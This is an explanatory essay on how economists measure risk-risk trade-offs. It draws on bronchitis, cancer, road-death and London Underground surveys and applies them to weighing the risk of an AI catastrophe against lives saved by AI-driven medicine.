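# Trading the Risk of an AI Catastrophe Against Lives Saved by AI Medicine: How People Can Be Asked, and What They Answer

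## What it means to trade one risk of death for another

A risk-risk trade-off is a choice in which a person accepts more of one risk to have less of another, with no money involved. Since about 1990, economists have used such choices to find out how bad people think one kind of death or illness is compared with another. The same kind of choice now underlies an argument about how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI). In an example with invented numbers, a person has a 10 percent chance of dying of disease in the next twenty years if AI development goes slowly. If it goes fast, AI finds better medicines sooner and that chance falls to 8 percent, but there is also a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

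Somebody who cares only about being alive in twenty years should prefer the fast path, because the total chance of death falls from 10 percent to about 9. Others would turn it down, because in the 1 percent of cases where the catastrophe happens, their children and everyone else would die too. Someone who is already ill might accept a risk far higher than 1 percent. What probability of an AI catastrophe (an event caused by AI that kills all or nearly all people) would people accept in return for cures or longer lives? Economists have tools for asking such questions, and the older ones use money.

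### Pricing a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. If the hazard stays, one of them will die on average. The group would therefore pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses the measure to judge pollution rules, does the same calculation in *Mortality Risk Valuation* with 100,000 people and $100 each. The agency warns that the result is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Nobody in the example knows whose death the money prevents. The EPA has proposed changing the name to "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual one sounds like a price on individual lives.

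The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes, and there is a theoretical reason for the income adjustment.

Much of the evidence behind such figures comes from wages. Other things equal, riskier jobs pay more, and researchers infer from the premium how much money workers want for bearing risk. *The Value of Risks to Life and Health* (Viscusi 1993) reviews this work and calculates a worker's price for a little more danger by dividing how much better it is for the worker to be healthy than injured or dead by what one more dollar is worth to that worker. Richer workers have more to lose and usually get less out of one more dollar,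 so they want more money for the same danger. Any answer in dollars therefore reflects both how much people mind a risk and how much money they have.

### A second risk in place of money

Some people cannot imagine taking on a higher risk of serious illness for any finite sum. *Pricing Environmental Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1991) developed the risk-risk method in a survey about chronic bronchitis, partly because money questions sometimes drew "alarmist" answers from such people. Budgets also limit what people can offer, however frightened they are. Two risks share a unit, unlike dollars and deaths, and Viscusi and colleagues suspected that people would find two risks easier to compare, though they had not formally tested this. They also had officials in mind, many of whom hesitate to base decisions on health benefits measured in dollars.

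The size of the risk from AI creates a further difficulty. The EPA's rules typically change a person's chance of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. At $10 million per expected death, a 10 percent chance of death would be valued at $1 million per person, which most people do not have. Researchers cannot simply scale up from small risks either, because willingness to pay need not double when the risk reduction doubles, as Viscusi and colleagues pointed out. Asking people to trade one risk against another removes the budget limit, but some respondents still refuse any increase in the risk they fear more, however large the reduction in the other.

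A risk-risk survey offers a person two options and changes one of the risks until the person finds the options equally good. The level of risk at which this happens is the indifference point. In an illustration from Viscusi and colleagues, someone is choosing between two places to live. In the first, 75 people in 100,000 develop chronic bronchitis each year and 15 in 100,000 die in car accidents. In the second, 65 develop bronchitis and 19 die in car accidents. A person who finds the two places equally good accepts 4 more car deaths per 100,000 in return for 10 fewer cases of bronchitis. The exchange rate between two risks is how much of one a person accepts per unit cut in the other. Here it is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4 car deaths per case of bronchitis avoided. Economists call this rate the marginal rate of substitution.

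The exchange rate also measures how bad the two outcomes are, and a little algebra shows why. Let *d* be a person's chance of dying of disease, *c* the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and U the value the person puts on each outcome. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, weighs each outcome by its probability, so that a path is worth

*d* × U(disease death) + *c* × U(catastrophe) + (1 − *d* − *c*) × U(life)

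Write this out once for the slow path and once for the fast one. At the indifference point the two are equal, and collecting terms gives

(cut in *d*) × [U(life) − U(disease death)] = (rise in *c*) × [U(life) − U(catastrophe)]

Each square bracket is a loss, the distance between staying alive and one way of dying. Rearranged:

**exchange rate = (rise in *c*) ÷ (cut in *d*) = (loss from disease death) ÷ (loss from catastrophe)**

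McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, use the same result for cancer and road accidents, and show that the exchange rate equals the ratio of the two values of a statistical life. Both values are divided by what a dollar is worth to the person, so that term cancels. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive used such a ratio when it valued preventing a cancer death at twice the value of preventing a road death. Someone with those preferences would accept two extra chances of dying on the road to avoid one chance of dying of cancer.

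In the opening example, the fast path cuts the risk of dying of disease by 2 percentage points and adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe. A person who finds the two paths equally good has an exchange rate of one half and regards the catastrophe as twice as bad as dying of disease. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad would accept only a 0.02 percent risk of catastrophe for the same medicines. Someone who cares only about their own survival, and who would die at about the same age from either cause, has a rate of one and should accept up to 2 percent.

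### Why AI is an awkward case

Each respondent in the bronchitis survey chose a place to live only for themselves, but the risk of an AI catastrophe is shared, because it would strike everyone at once. A person's odds of dying can be similar under both kinds of risk. Viscusi's 1993 list of annual risks of death puts motor vehicle accidents at 1 in 5,000 and an asteroid impact at 1 in 6,000. In a country of 250 million people, a risk of 1 in 5,000 that strikes people separately kills about 50,000 of them every year. If the same risk were wholly shared, most years would pass with no deaths, and then one year everyone would die. Viscusi compared such hazards by how much a given sum could reduce each, and guessed that better highway guardrails were a better buy than nuclear weapons for deflecting asteroids. That is a sensible way to spend a safety budget, but it doesn't show whether people think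 the two patterns of death are equally bad. The EPA notes that people will often pay more for a safety measure when it protects others as well as themselves, so a person's loss from a catastrophe may well include much more than their own death.

People also can't opt out of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which has a single level for the whole world. In the labor market, the workers who mind danger most can take safer jobs, and the dangerous jobs go to people who will do them for less extra pay, so each person ends up near the risk they would choose. If some people would accept a 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe and others no more than one in a million, any policy will expose many people to more risk than they agreed to. The usual defense of policies with winners and losers, that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, does not help much here, because nobody would be left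 to pay or be paid after a catastrophe. Governments could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, but that is another risk-dollar trade-off, with the problems described above.

A survey designer can state a risk as "75 in 100,000", and respondents can take it as given. For bronchitis and car crashes, which happen every year, designers can base such numbers on records. An AI catastrophe has no such record, so its probability has to be forecast, as does the number of lives AI medicine would save.

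The most modest forecast for AI medicine is that AI will find promising drugs faster and shorten the path to approval by years; the boldest is that people will live many times as long as they do now. By late 2026 there was decent evidence for faster discovery and much less for the rest. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a protein to target and a molecule to block it, for a lung-scarring disease with high mortality. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the industry norm at three to five years. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose of the drug, rentosertib, gained 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3. A trial with about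 320 patients began in September 2026, and its registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. As of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the drugmaker Takeda with data from nearly 3,000 patients. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. The research chief of Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

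How fast AI medicine can save lives depends in large part on laboratory experiments and clinical trials. OpenAI noted that computer-only tests of protein-design models such as its GPT-4b micro are "often of limited value", since better scores may not mean a more useful protein. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* similarly attributed biology's lag behind mathematics and physics to the need to do experiments. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". The review found that AI-derived drugs run into the same trouble as any others in mid-stage trials, which test whether a drug works in large and varied groups of patients.

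Some AI advocates argue that slowing the most advanced AI would delay life-saving medicines, and they could well be right. But judging the trade requires knowing how much lower a person's chance of dying would be with fast AI development than with slow development. Nobody has measured that. The drug candidate closest to approval treats a skin disease that seldom kills, and it will be years before anyone knows whether rentosertib, which is meant to treat a deadly disease, works.

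### Accepting a risk and believing in it

People who follow AI often quote their P(doom), their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A person's maximum acceptable risk is the highest probability of a bad outcome that they would accept for a stated benefit, so it is a preference, whereas P(doom) is a belief. Someone with a P(doom) of 10 percent may want to go ahead because they would accept 20 percent for a cure for cancer, while someone who puts the probability at 1 percent may want to stop because they would accept no more than 0.1 percent. If a poll asks only how likely a catastrophe is, its readers can't tell which of these two people wants faster development, and they may well guess wrong. A better cure should raise the risk a person will accept, but it gives them no reason to think a catastrophe more or less likely.

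Respondents' own beliefs about a risk can affect their answers even when the survey states the odds. Viscusi and colleagues showed everyone the same risk figures but told respondents that the figures were based on their own driving and smoking habits, so that people would accept them. Even so, the researchers suspected that some drivers thought they were safer than the stated odds. Such drivers would accept extra car risk too easily, and the estimated exchange rate would be too high. Surveys about AI are prone to the same error on a larger scale. A respondent who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible can accept a stated 10 percent chance of one, and the survey will mistake that disbelief for a willingness to take the risk.

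No large representative survey appears to have asked the public about the exact trade between an AI catastrophe and AI medicine, so there is little direct evidence of how people would answer. Researchers have to infer the likely answers from related evidence: surveys about ordinary risks, studies of patients who face dangerous treatments, calculations from life expectancy, thought experiments, and polls about either the dangers of AI or its medical benefits.

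## Survey experiments that trade one fatal risk against another

The survey that introduced the risk-risk method asked about chronic bronchitis. A marketing firm recruited 389 shoppers, with an average age of about 33, at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and they took the survey on a computer. The survey described chronic bronchitis as a lifelong illness, so the shoppers were trading the risk of an illness against the risk of death. Later researchers adapted the procedure to compare one way of dying with another.

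### How a computer finds an indifference point

Few people know much about chronic bronchitis, so respondents answered about 40 preparatory questions before the program offered any trade. It described 13 consequences of a severe case, including regular wheezing, periods of depression and the need for a portable oxygen tank, and asked respondents to rate how bad each would be. Viscusi and colleagues collected these ratings to get people to think about the disease before choosing, and did not base their estimates on them.

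Respondents then imagined moving to one of two places, both safer than where they lived. Nobody had to accept more risk than they already faced, which probably made the choice easier to take seriously. It also makes the survey less like a choice about AI, which would add a risk of catastrophe to the risks people already have.

The shoppers first answered a practice question. Area A had 75 cases of bronchitis and 15 car deaths a year per 100,000 people, and Area B had 55 and 11, so B was better on both counts. About a fifth of the shoppers chose A. After the program explained the question again, fewer than 1 percent still got it wrong, and the researchers excluded them.

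The real trade started with the same Area A against a new Area B, which had 55 cases of bronchitis and 19 car deaths. After each answer, the program changed one number. The table below shows how it could reach the indifference point in the earlier example, at 65 cases and 19 deaths. The first and last rows are Viscusi and colleagues' numbers, and the two in the middle are illustrative.

| Question | Area A: bronchitis, car deaths | Area B: bronchitis, car deaths | Answer | Car deaths accepted per case of bronchitis avoided |
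|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75, 15 | 55, 19 | B is better | more than 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 75, 15 | 60, 19 | B is better | more than 4 ÷ 15 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 75, 15 | 70, 19 | A is better | less than 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 75, 15 | 65, 19 | equally good | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |

Somebody who prefers A at the first question minds car deaths more, so the program lowers the car deaths in B instead. If that person finds the two areas equally good when B has 55 cases and 17 deaths, the exchange rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. The researchers chose the opening numbers so that about half of the respondents would prefer each area, which kept the series short and made the starting point less likely to influence the result.

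Under expected utility theory, an exchange rate of 0.4 also means that the person would find life with chronic bronchitis exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of death and a 60 percent chance of good health. A safety agency can use such numbers to convert illnesses into an equivalent number of deaths. It can then compare a rule that prevents bronchitis with one that prevents car crashes without putting a dollar value on either.

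### What the shoppers answered

By the last question in a series, one area is at least as good as the other on both risks and better on one, so anyone who understands the task and cares about both risks should have switched before then. Viscusi and colleagues excluded the answers of people who never switched, switched only at the last question, became indifferent only at the last question, reversed their first choice when the program restarted the series, or found every pair equally good. On the bronchitis question, 102 of the 389 respondents failed at least one check, and 53 of them had switched only at the last question. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents gave consistent answers that reached an indifference point.

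The median exchange rate was 0.32, so for the middle respondent a risk of chronic bronchitis counted 32 percent as much as an equal risk of death. The mean was higher, at 0.68, because a few people gave very high answers. A tenth of respondents had rates of 0.12 or lower, and those at the top had a rate of 4, the maximum the program could record.

About a fifth of the sample rated bronchitis as worse than death. They may have meant it, since the illness could involve an oxygen tank and depression. Some may also have been drivers who thought their own risk of dying was lower than the stated odds.

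Each half of the sample also answered a money question. The median price was $457,000 per case of bronchitis avoided in one half and $2.29 million per car death avoided in the other. The ratio of the two is 20 percent, compared with 32 percent from the direct question, which Viscusi and colleagues thought was reasonably close for a first attempt. The means agree much less closely. The mean prices were $883,000 and $8.2 million, a ratio of 11 percent, while the mean exchange rate from the direct question was 68 percent. A few respondents had put the price of avoiding a death at up to $80 million, and the researchers doubted that these people could handle a choice between a slightly higher cost of living and a tiny change in the risk of a crash.

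### The same survey with people who know the disease

If answers about an unfamiliar illness are mostly guesswork, people who have seen the illness up close should answer differently. *The Effect of Information on Health Risk Valuations* (Krupnick and Cropper, 1992) tested this with 189 people in the Washington, DC area who had a relative with chronic lung disease. Half took the mall survey unchanged. The other half took a version in which a case of lung disease like their relative's replaced the standard description.

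Familiarity seems to have mattered a lot on the money question. The average price of avoiding a case was about $0.9 million in the mall and about $2.1 million among the relatives who took the same survey. Living costs were only about 10 percent higher in Washington than in Greensboro, too little to explain the gap. On the risk-risk question, the averages were almost identical, at 0.68 and 0.67 car deaths per case. Describing the relative's own illness also raised the money answers but did not clearly change the risk-risk answers.

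Krupnick and Cropper took this as a sign that risk-risk answers are more stable. A referee suggested instead that individual answers varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed, especially with only 77 usable answers from relatives who took the unchanged survey. They replied that the gap between the two averages was small, under 15 percent. That is a fair answer, though a small gap between two noisy averages can be due to chance. They also offered a third explanation, that people who have watched a relative struggle to breathe may become more afraid of every kind of harm, including car crashes. The rate at which they trade one risk against another would then stay the same, while the amounts they would pay to reduce each risk would rise.

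Over three trades, 45 percent of the relatives gave at least one inconsistent answer, compared with 64 percent of the mall shoppers. The relatives had made a special trip, for which they received $25, and took the survey in a quiet room with somebody there to answer questions. They also seemed to learn as they went. Four of them found every pair equally good in the first trade, and none did so again in the second, whereas nine of the 15 shoppers who gave that answer repeated it. Researchers can therefore prevent some of the mistakes in a risk-risk survey by improving the setting.

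### Cancer against car crashes

Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1996), in *A reference lottery metric for valuing health*, applied the method to a nerve disease and to lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph system. People's exchange rates closely tracked their separate ratings of how much they dreaded each disease, which is some evidence that the computer survey measured a real preference. The EPA's *Morbidity and Mortality* (2006), a volume of workshop papers, summarizes the cancer results. Among 727 adults in Greensboro, the median respondent thought terminal lymphoma exactly as bad as a fatal car crash. The survey did not tell respondents how many years the cancer would take to appear.

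That delay matters for policy because a rule that cuts pollution today prevents cancers that would have appeared years from now. Van Houtven, Sullivan and Dockins (2008), in *Cancer premiums and latency effects*, included the delay in the question. An early version of their paper, in the EPA volume, describes the design in detail. The researchers invited 1,351 American households from a panel recruited by random telephone dialing, and 1,010 people completed the survey online.

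Each respondent imagined a job that required living in one of two areas for a year. At home, 100 people per million died in car crashes and 100 per million died of a particular cancer. One of the new areas had fewer car deaths and the other had fewer cancer deaths. The researchers randomly varied the type of cancer (stomach, liver or brain), the length of the illness (two or five years) and the latency (5, 15 or 25 years). Each person saw a timeline with their own age at exposure, at diagnosis and at death.

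Each person's main choice came at one of five fixed ratios between the two risk reductions, with no series of adjustments this time. For example, if one area avoids 70 car deaths per million and the other avoids 30 cancer deaths, the ratio is 2.33. The researchers looked at how the share of people choosing the low-cancer area fell as choosing it meant giving up more protection from car crashes. In the simplest version of their model, the share falls from about 75 percent at a ratio of 0.43 to about 50 percent at 2.33. An even split means the typical person finds the two areas equally good, so the average exchange rate was about 2.3 car deaths per cancer death.

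Separating the answers by latency gave a rate of about 3.2 with a 5-year delay, 2.4 with 15 years and 1.5 with 25 years. A straight line fits these well:

**car deaths accepted per cancer death avoided ≈ 3.7 − 0.085 × years of latency**

On that line a cancer death and an immediate car death count equally when the cancer takes about 31 years to appear.

The downward slope is more reliable than the numbers at either end. No respondent saw a ratio above 2.33, so the figure of 3.2 depends on the researchers' assumption that preferences follow a bell curve. That assumption also implies that about a fifth of people have an exchange rate below zero, as if they wanted more cancer. Presumably many of them were guessing or chose for reasons the model left out.

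Some of those reasons showed up in the data. A quarter of the respondents said they had considered a possible cure for cancer, and they were less likely to choose the low-cancer area. People who thought they were at higher risk of cancer than others chose it more often, although the survey had asked everyone to assume average risk. Both groups relied partly on their own beliefs, and anyone who expects AI to cure cancer within 25 years would probably answer the same way today, from their own beliefs.

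### Separating dread from delay

A cancer death differs from a car death in several ways. It usually comes later and follows a long illness, and the word "cancer" itself frightens people. McDonald and colleagues tried to measure these effects separately. In January 2012 they interviewed 157 residents of Newcastle upon Tyne, aged 30 to 50, in small groups. Each person faced ten trades between two causes of death, both with a starting risk of 1,000 in 60 million (Britain has roughly 60 million people). The person first chose which of the two risks to increase by 50 in 60 million. The researchers then showed them a table in which the increase they had accepted grew from row to row, and noted the row where they switched to the other risk.

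The table gives the average answers to seven of the ten trades. A value of 2 means that people considered the first death twice as bad as the second. Unless otherwise noted, each cancer death followed a year of illness, and each road death followed minutes or hours of suffering. The averages leave out the most extreme answers.

| First death | Second death | How many times as bad | 95 percent range |
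|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in 2 years | Road accident in 2 years | 9.3 | 4.8 to 18.2 |
| Cancer in 10 years | Road accident in 10 years | 9.8 | 4.9 to 19.7 |
| Cancer in 10 years, after 1–2 weeks of illness | Road accident in 10 years, after 1–2 weeks of illness | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Cancer in 2 years | Cancer in 10 years | 22.3 | 12.8 to 38.8 |
| Cancer in 2 years | Cancer in 25 years | 26.4 | 15.1 to 46.0 |
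| Cancer in 10 years | Road accident in 2 years | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Cancer in 25 years | Road accident in 2 years | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

When both deaths followed one or two weeks of illness, people thought dying of cancer was no worse than dying from a road accident, so the word "cancer" seems to have added nothing by itself. When the cancer death followed a year of illness, and both deaths happened in the same year, people thought cancer was more than nine times as bad, mostly because they dreaded the illness.

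Van Houtven and colleagues found no difference between two and five years of illness, but two features of their survey could explain why their result differs from Newcastle's. Each person saw only one length of illness, whereas people in Newcastle compared a longer illness directly with a shorter one, which makes the difference harder to ignore. The two surveys also covered different ranges, and going from six months to three years may matter more than going from two years to five.

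To turn their results into something a government could use, McDonald and colleagues proposed a formula:

**cancer death in year T ÷ road death in year t = (1 + x) ÷ (1 + r)^(T − t)**

In the formula, 1 + x is how many times as bad cancer would be if both deaths came in the same year, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a death counts for less with each year of delay. The last two rows of the table are enough to solve for both. Before rounding, people considered cancer in 10 years 0.814 times as bad as a road death in 2 years, and cancer in 25 years 0.280 times as bad. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.9, which must equal (1 + r)^15, so r is 7.4 percent a year. Putting r into the formula gives 1 + x = 1.43.

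The 1.43 is surprisingly far below the 9.3 that people gave when the researchers asked them directly about two deaths in the same year. The formula assumes that each extra year of delay makes a death count for less by the same percentage, but the other answers do not fit this assumption. Taken at face value, the comparison between cancer in 2 years and in 10 implies a discount rate of 47 percent a year, while the comparison between 2 years and 25 implies 15 percent. People seem to care a lot about whether they die soon or later, but much less about how much later.

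McDonald and colleagues suggested something similar, and noted that their formula also works with other patterns of discounting. They based the 1.43 on the mixed comparisons because everyone answered those first, before the other questions could influence them. The figure is also close to what some earlier surveys found. Still, a government that wanted to know how much worse cancer is than a road death in the same year could get either 1.4 or 9 from this study.

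They reached a clearer conclusion about Britain's policy of counting a cancer death as two road deaths. They found no support for doubling, because a cancer death ten years away counted about the same as a road death in the next year or two. The earlier surveys they listed gave estimates ranging from no difference in some American studies to 1.8 or 1.9 in Italy, 2.5 in the Czech Republic, and 3 in a study by Van Houtven and colleagues with a 5-year delay. Respondents in those surveys were told very different things about delay and illness, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population* reports that regulators normally apply the standard value of a statistical life to any risk of death, and that economists still debate whether cancer should be an exception.

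### When the benefit comes later than the harm

Surveys that ask what people would pay also show that they discount delayed risks. In *Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2006) found that people aged 40 to 60 would pay less than half as much for a lower risk of death if the reduction was delayed by 10 to 30 years. The discount rates were 8 percent a year in Canada and 4.5 percent in the United States. People discount delayed risks partly because a person who dies at 65 loses fewer years than one who dies at 40, and someone facing a risk at 65 may die of something else first. But Van Houtven and colleagues found that delay still mattered after they accounted for people's own estimates of their chances of surviving that long.

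Discounting can reverse a decision. The fast path in the opening example cut the risk of dying of disease by 2 percentage points and added 1 point to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would come almost immediately, while the medicines would prevent deaths 20 years from now. At a discount rate of 4.5 percent a year, a death in 20 years counts for 41 percent of a death today (1 ÷ 1.045^20), so the 2-point cut is worth about 0.8 points of immediate risk. At 8 percent it is worth about 0.4. Without discounting, a person who cares only about their own survival would accept up to 2 points of added catastrophe risk. At either discount rate, they would reject the 1 point that the fast path adds.

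If the cures come first and the catastrophe decades later, discounting has the opposite effect. With a 20-year gap and a rate of 4.5 percent, the same person would accept nearly 5 points of catastrophe risk for the 2-point cut. If a survey question gives the two probabilities but no dates, respondents must assume their own, so two people with the same preferences could give opposite answers.

### Do the answers follow the size of the risk?

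Under expected utility theory, the exchange rate is a ratio of two losses and should not depend on the researcher's starting numbers. Some respondents in the mall study also answered a second bronchitis trade with a different starting point, in which Area B had 95 cases of bronchitis and 11 car deaths. In Krupnick and Cropper's reanalysis of these answers, the mean rate was 0.68 in the first trade and 0.62 in the second, and the median was 0.32 in the first and 0.27 in the second. This is good agreement for a method with so many inconsistent individual answers.

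Practice questions can also bias people's answers. In the survey by Van Houtven and colleagues, half of the respondents practiced on an example where the low-cancer area was clearly better, and the other half on one where the low-car-death area was clearly better. Each group then leaned toward the area that had been better in its example. The researchers had included the examples to help people understand the task, and acknowledged that the examples had probably created a starting-point bias.

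The Newcastle results on delay are more worrying. Most people should mind a cancer death in 2 years more when the alternative is 25 years away than when it is 10 years away. But 58 percent of those who answered both questions gave the same answer to each. Similarly, 40 percent gave the same answer whether the extra illness lasted six months or two and a half years. McDonald and colleagues suggested that many people may see little difference between 10 years and 25, and that round numbers could produce identical answers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully accounts for the identical answers about length of illness.

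These studies all used small risks. The mall survey used risks of tens of cases per 100,000, the American cancer survey used at most 100 deaths per million, and the Newcastle survey started from about 1 in 60,000. Questions about AI often involve risks of 1 percent or more, at least a hundred times the largest risk in the cancer surveys. Whether people's exchange rates stay the same at such large risks is an open question, and the answers about delay are a reason to doubt that they do.

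### Extreme answers and people who never trade

A single extreme answer can greatly change an average. In the mall survey, one person gave the highest possible answer to both halves of the calculation, which implied that avoiding one case of bronchitis was worth $320 million to them. Viscusi and colleagues suspected that this person had not understood the task. They relied on the median and reported the whole distribution so that readers could see such cases.

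McDonald and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They had planned to ask about reductions in risk, but pilot respondents found this too difficult and gave implausibly high answers. Switching to increases in risk helped only somewhat, so they added a pie chart that showed how much a larger increase would add to the person's total chance of dying. Even then, some people preferred a one-in-two chance of dying of the cause they feared less to an extra 50-in-60-million chance of dying of the other. The researchers removed answers this extreme, which cut the average from 52 to 22 in the comparison between cancer in 2 years and cancer in 10.

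They also used the geometric mean, the usual choice for ratios. If one person thinks a cancer death is four times as bad as a road death and another thinks it is a quarter as bad, the ordinary mean of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which makes cancer look twice as bad. But if the same two people are asked how bad a road death is compared with a cancer death, the ordinary mean makes road deaths look twice as bad. The geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, is 1 both ways. Britain, however, defines the value of a statistical life as an ordinary mean, so researchers who want their results used in British policy cannot just ignore the high answers. The choice of average also matters outside government policy, because a vote on how much risk to accept would roughly follow the median, while a total of everybody's gains and losses depends on the mean, and in these surveys one could be twice the other.

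People who refuse to trade at all are harder to deal with. Some Newcastle respondents said that no increase in one risk would make them accept more of the other, and the researchers excluded those answers as protests. The mall researchers excluded everyone who switched only at the last question, where one area was no worse on either risk. Krupnick and Cropper pointed out that these people may have had preferences too strong for the program to measure, since it stopped at a rate of 4. When they included such people at the highest or lowest rate the program allowed, the average values rose, but the result of the comparison between the relatives and the shoppers was the same.

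Excluding these people changes the averages for bronchitis but not the general picture, whereas for an AI catastrophe it could change the picture completely. Many people might refuse any added chance of human extinction, whatever medicine they got in return, and under the usual rules a researcher could discard them as confused. The exchange rate would then describe only the people willing to trade.

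Some reluctance to trade comes from the way researchers ask. In 2013, economists tested this by asking 180 students at Newcastle University to choose between jobs in areas with different risks of minor, serious and fatal road injuries. Some students said equal increases in the risk of two very different injuries were equally bad, and would not change their answer. Others would accept almost any increase in the risk of the milder injury to avoid a slightly higher risk of the worse one.

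Half of the students first played a game with real money. They started with ten tokens worth £1 each and chose between wheels with 100,000 segments, on which they could lose three, eight or all ten tokens. These students were then less likely than the others to call the two injuries equally bad, and their answers were less spread out. Separately, some students saw each risk as a total, such as 605 in 100,000, while others saw only the increase, such as 5 in 100,000. Those who saw totals were less likely to keep choosing the milder injury almost no matter how much higher its risk was. The game did not clearly reduce that tendency, and showing totals did not clearly reduce how many students called the injuries equally bad.

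Three-quarters of these students were taking economics degrees, so the general public might not learn as much from the game. The economists had no reason to think that the public was less prone to the two habits. If the public is no less prone, some of the refusals in earlier surveys were probably artifacts of the questions. Researchers cannot learn from the game how many of the people who still refuse after practice really mean it, and in a survey about AI that number could matter more than the exchange rate.

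## Whether people weigh deaths in a single disaster more heavily

The deaths in the surveys described so far happen separately, from lung disease, cancer or road injuries. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone at about the same time. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same whether there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies or each person separately has a 1 percent chance of dying. People might still rank the two very differently.

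### Two hazards in a town of 100 people

Suppose a town of 100 people lives below a dam, which has a 1 percent chance of bursting this year and drowning everybody. A second town of 100 has no dam, but a disease gives each resident a 1 percent chance of dying this year, independently of the others. Each town expects one death. The chances of particular outcomes look nothing alike:

| Deaths this year | Town with the dam | Town with the disease |
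|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 37.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 6.1% |
| 4 to 99 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1% | practically 0 |

A person who wants above all to avoid disasters will choose the disease. One way to quantify this preference is to count an event that kills N people as N² units of harm instead of N. The dam's expected harm is then 0.01 × 100² = 100. The disease's is 1.99, the average of N² over the outcomes in the table, so the dam is about 50 times as bad by this measure.

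A person who wants everyone to share the same fate may choose the dam, because in the town with the disease there is a 63 percent chance that some residents die while their neighbors live, and in the town with the dam that never happens. Economists call this concern risk equity, and it conflicts with the wish to avoid disasters. For example, a town could rule out a disaster by drawing lots so that exactly one resident dies each year. Everyone's risk would still be 1 percent, but the outcome would always be unequal.

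In a household of four, the disease has a 3.9 percent chance of killing at least one member and only a 1-in-100-million chance of killing all four. The dam has a 1 percent chance of killing all four and otherwise kills none of them. Parents could reasonably prefer the dam if they most fear outliving a child, or the disease if they most fear the whole family dying.

A dam failure could also prevent future generations from being born. Suppose that, without a disaster, the town would be home to 100 new people in each of the next ten generations. The dam threatens those 1,000 people as well as the 100 living now, so the expected loss is 1 percent of 1,100, or 11 lives. The disease usually leaves enough survivors to keep the town going, so its expected loss stays close to one life. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, the 1,000 do not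 add to the loss. Outsiders could also resettle a real town after a flood, but there would be no outsiders to resettle the world if everyone died.

These differences change the answer in the opening example, where a person who cares only about their own survival would accept up to 2 points of added catastrophe risk. Someone who considers a death in a shared catastrophe 11 times as bad as a separate death would accept about 0.18 points, and someone who judges a disaster by the square of its death toll would accept far less.

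### Thirty deaths on the London Underground

Most evidence on what people prefer comes from transport. After a fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground funded research on how much it should spend on safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the results. Many experts assumed that the public gave more weight to deaths in large accidents. In 1994 British Rail acted on that assumption and valued preventing a death at £2 million where many people were at risk or had little control, 2.8 times the figure for roads. It chose the multiplier by asking people with long experience of safety decisions.

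In early 1994, Jones-Lee and the economist Graham Loomes ran 30 focus groups, each with six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. They first asked whether participants agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 people who answered, two-thirds disagreed and 20 percent agreed.

Participants then chose between two safety programs that cost the same. One would prevent 25 to 30 deaths in large accidents over the next 25 years, and the other would prevent as many in small accidents. Anyone with a preference also said how many deaths the small-accident program would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. If preventing 15 deaths in small accidents was as good as preventing 30 in large ones, a death in a large accident counted half as much as one in a small accident. In a separate question, the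 researchers compared small Underground accidents with small road accidents to separate the effect of the number killed from that of the setting.

| Deaths compared | Preferred preventing the first | Equally good | Preferred preventing the second | First death relative to second, original average | First death relative to second, revised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Underground accidents, small Underground accidents | 23% | 31% | 46% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
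| Small Underground accidents, small road accidents | 41% | 44% | 15% | 1.51 | 1.16 |

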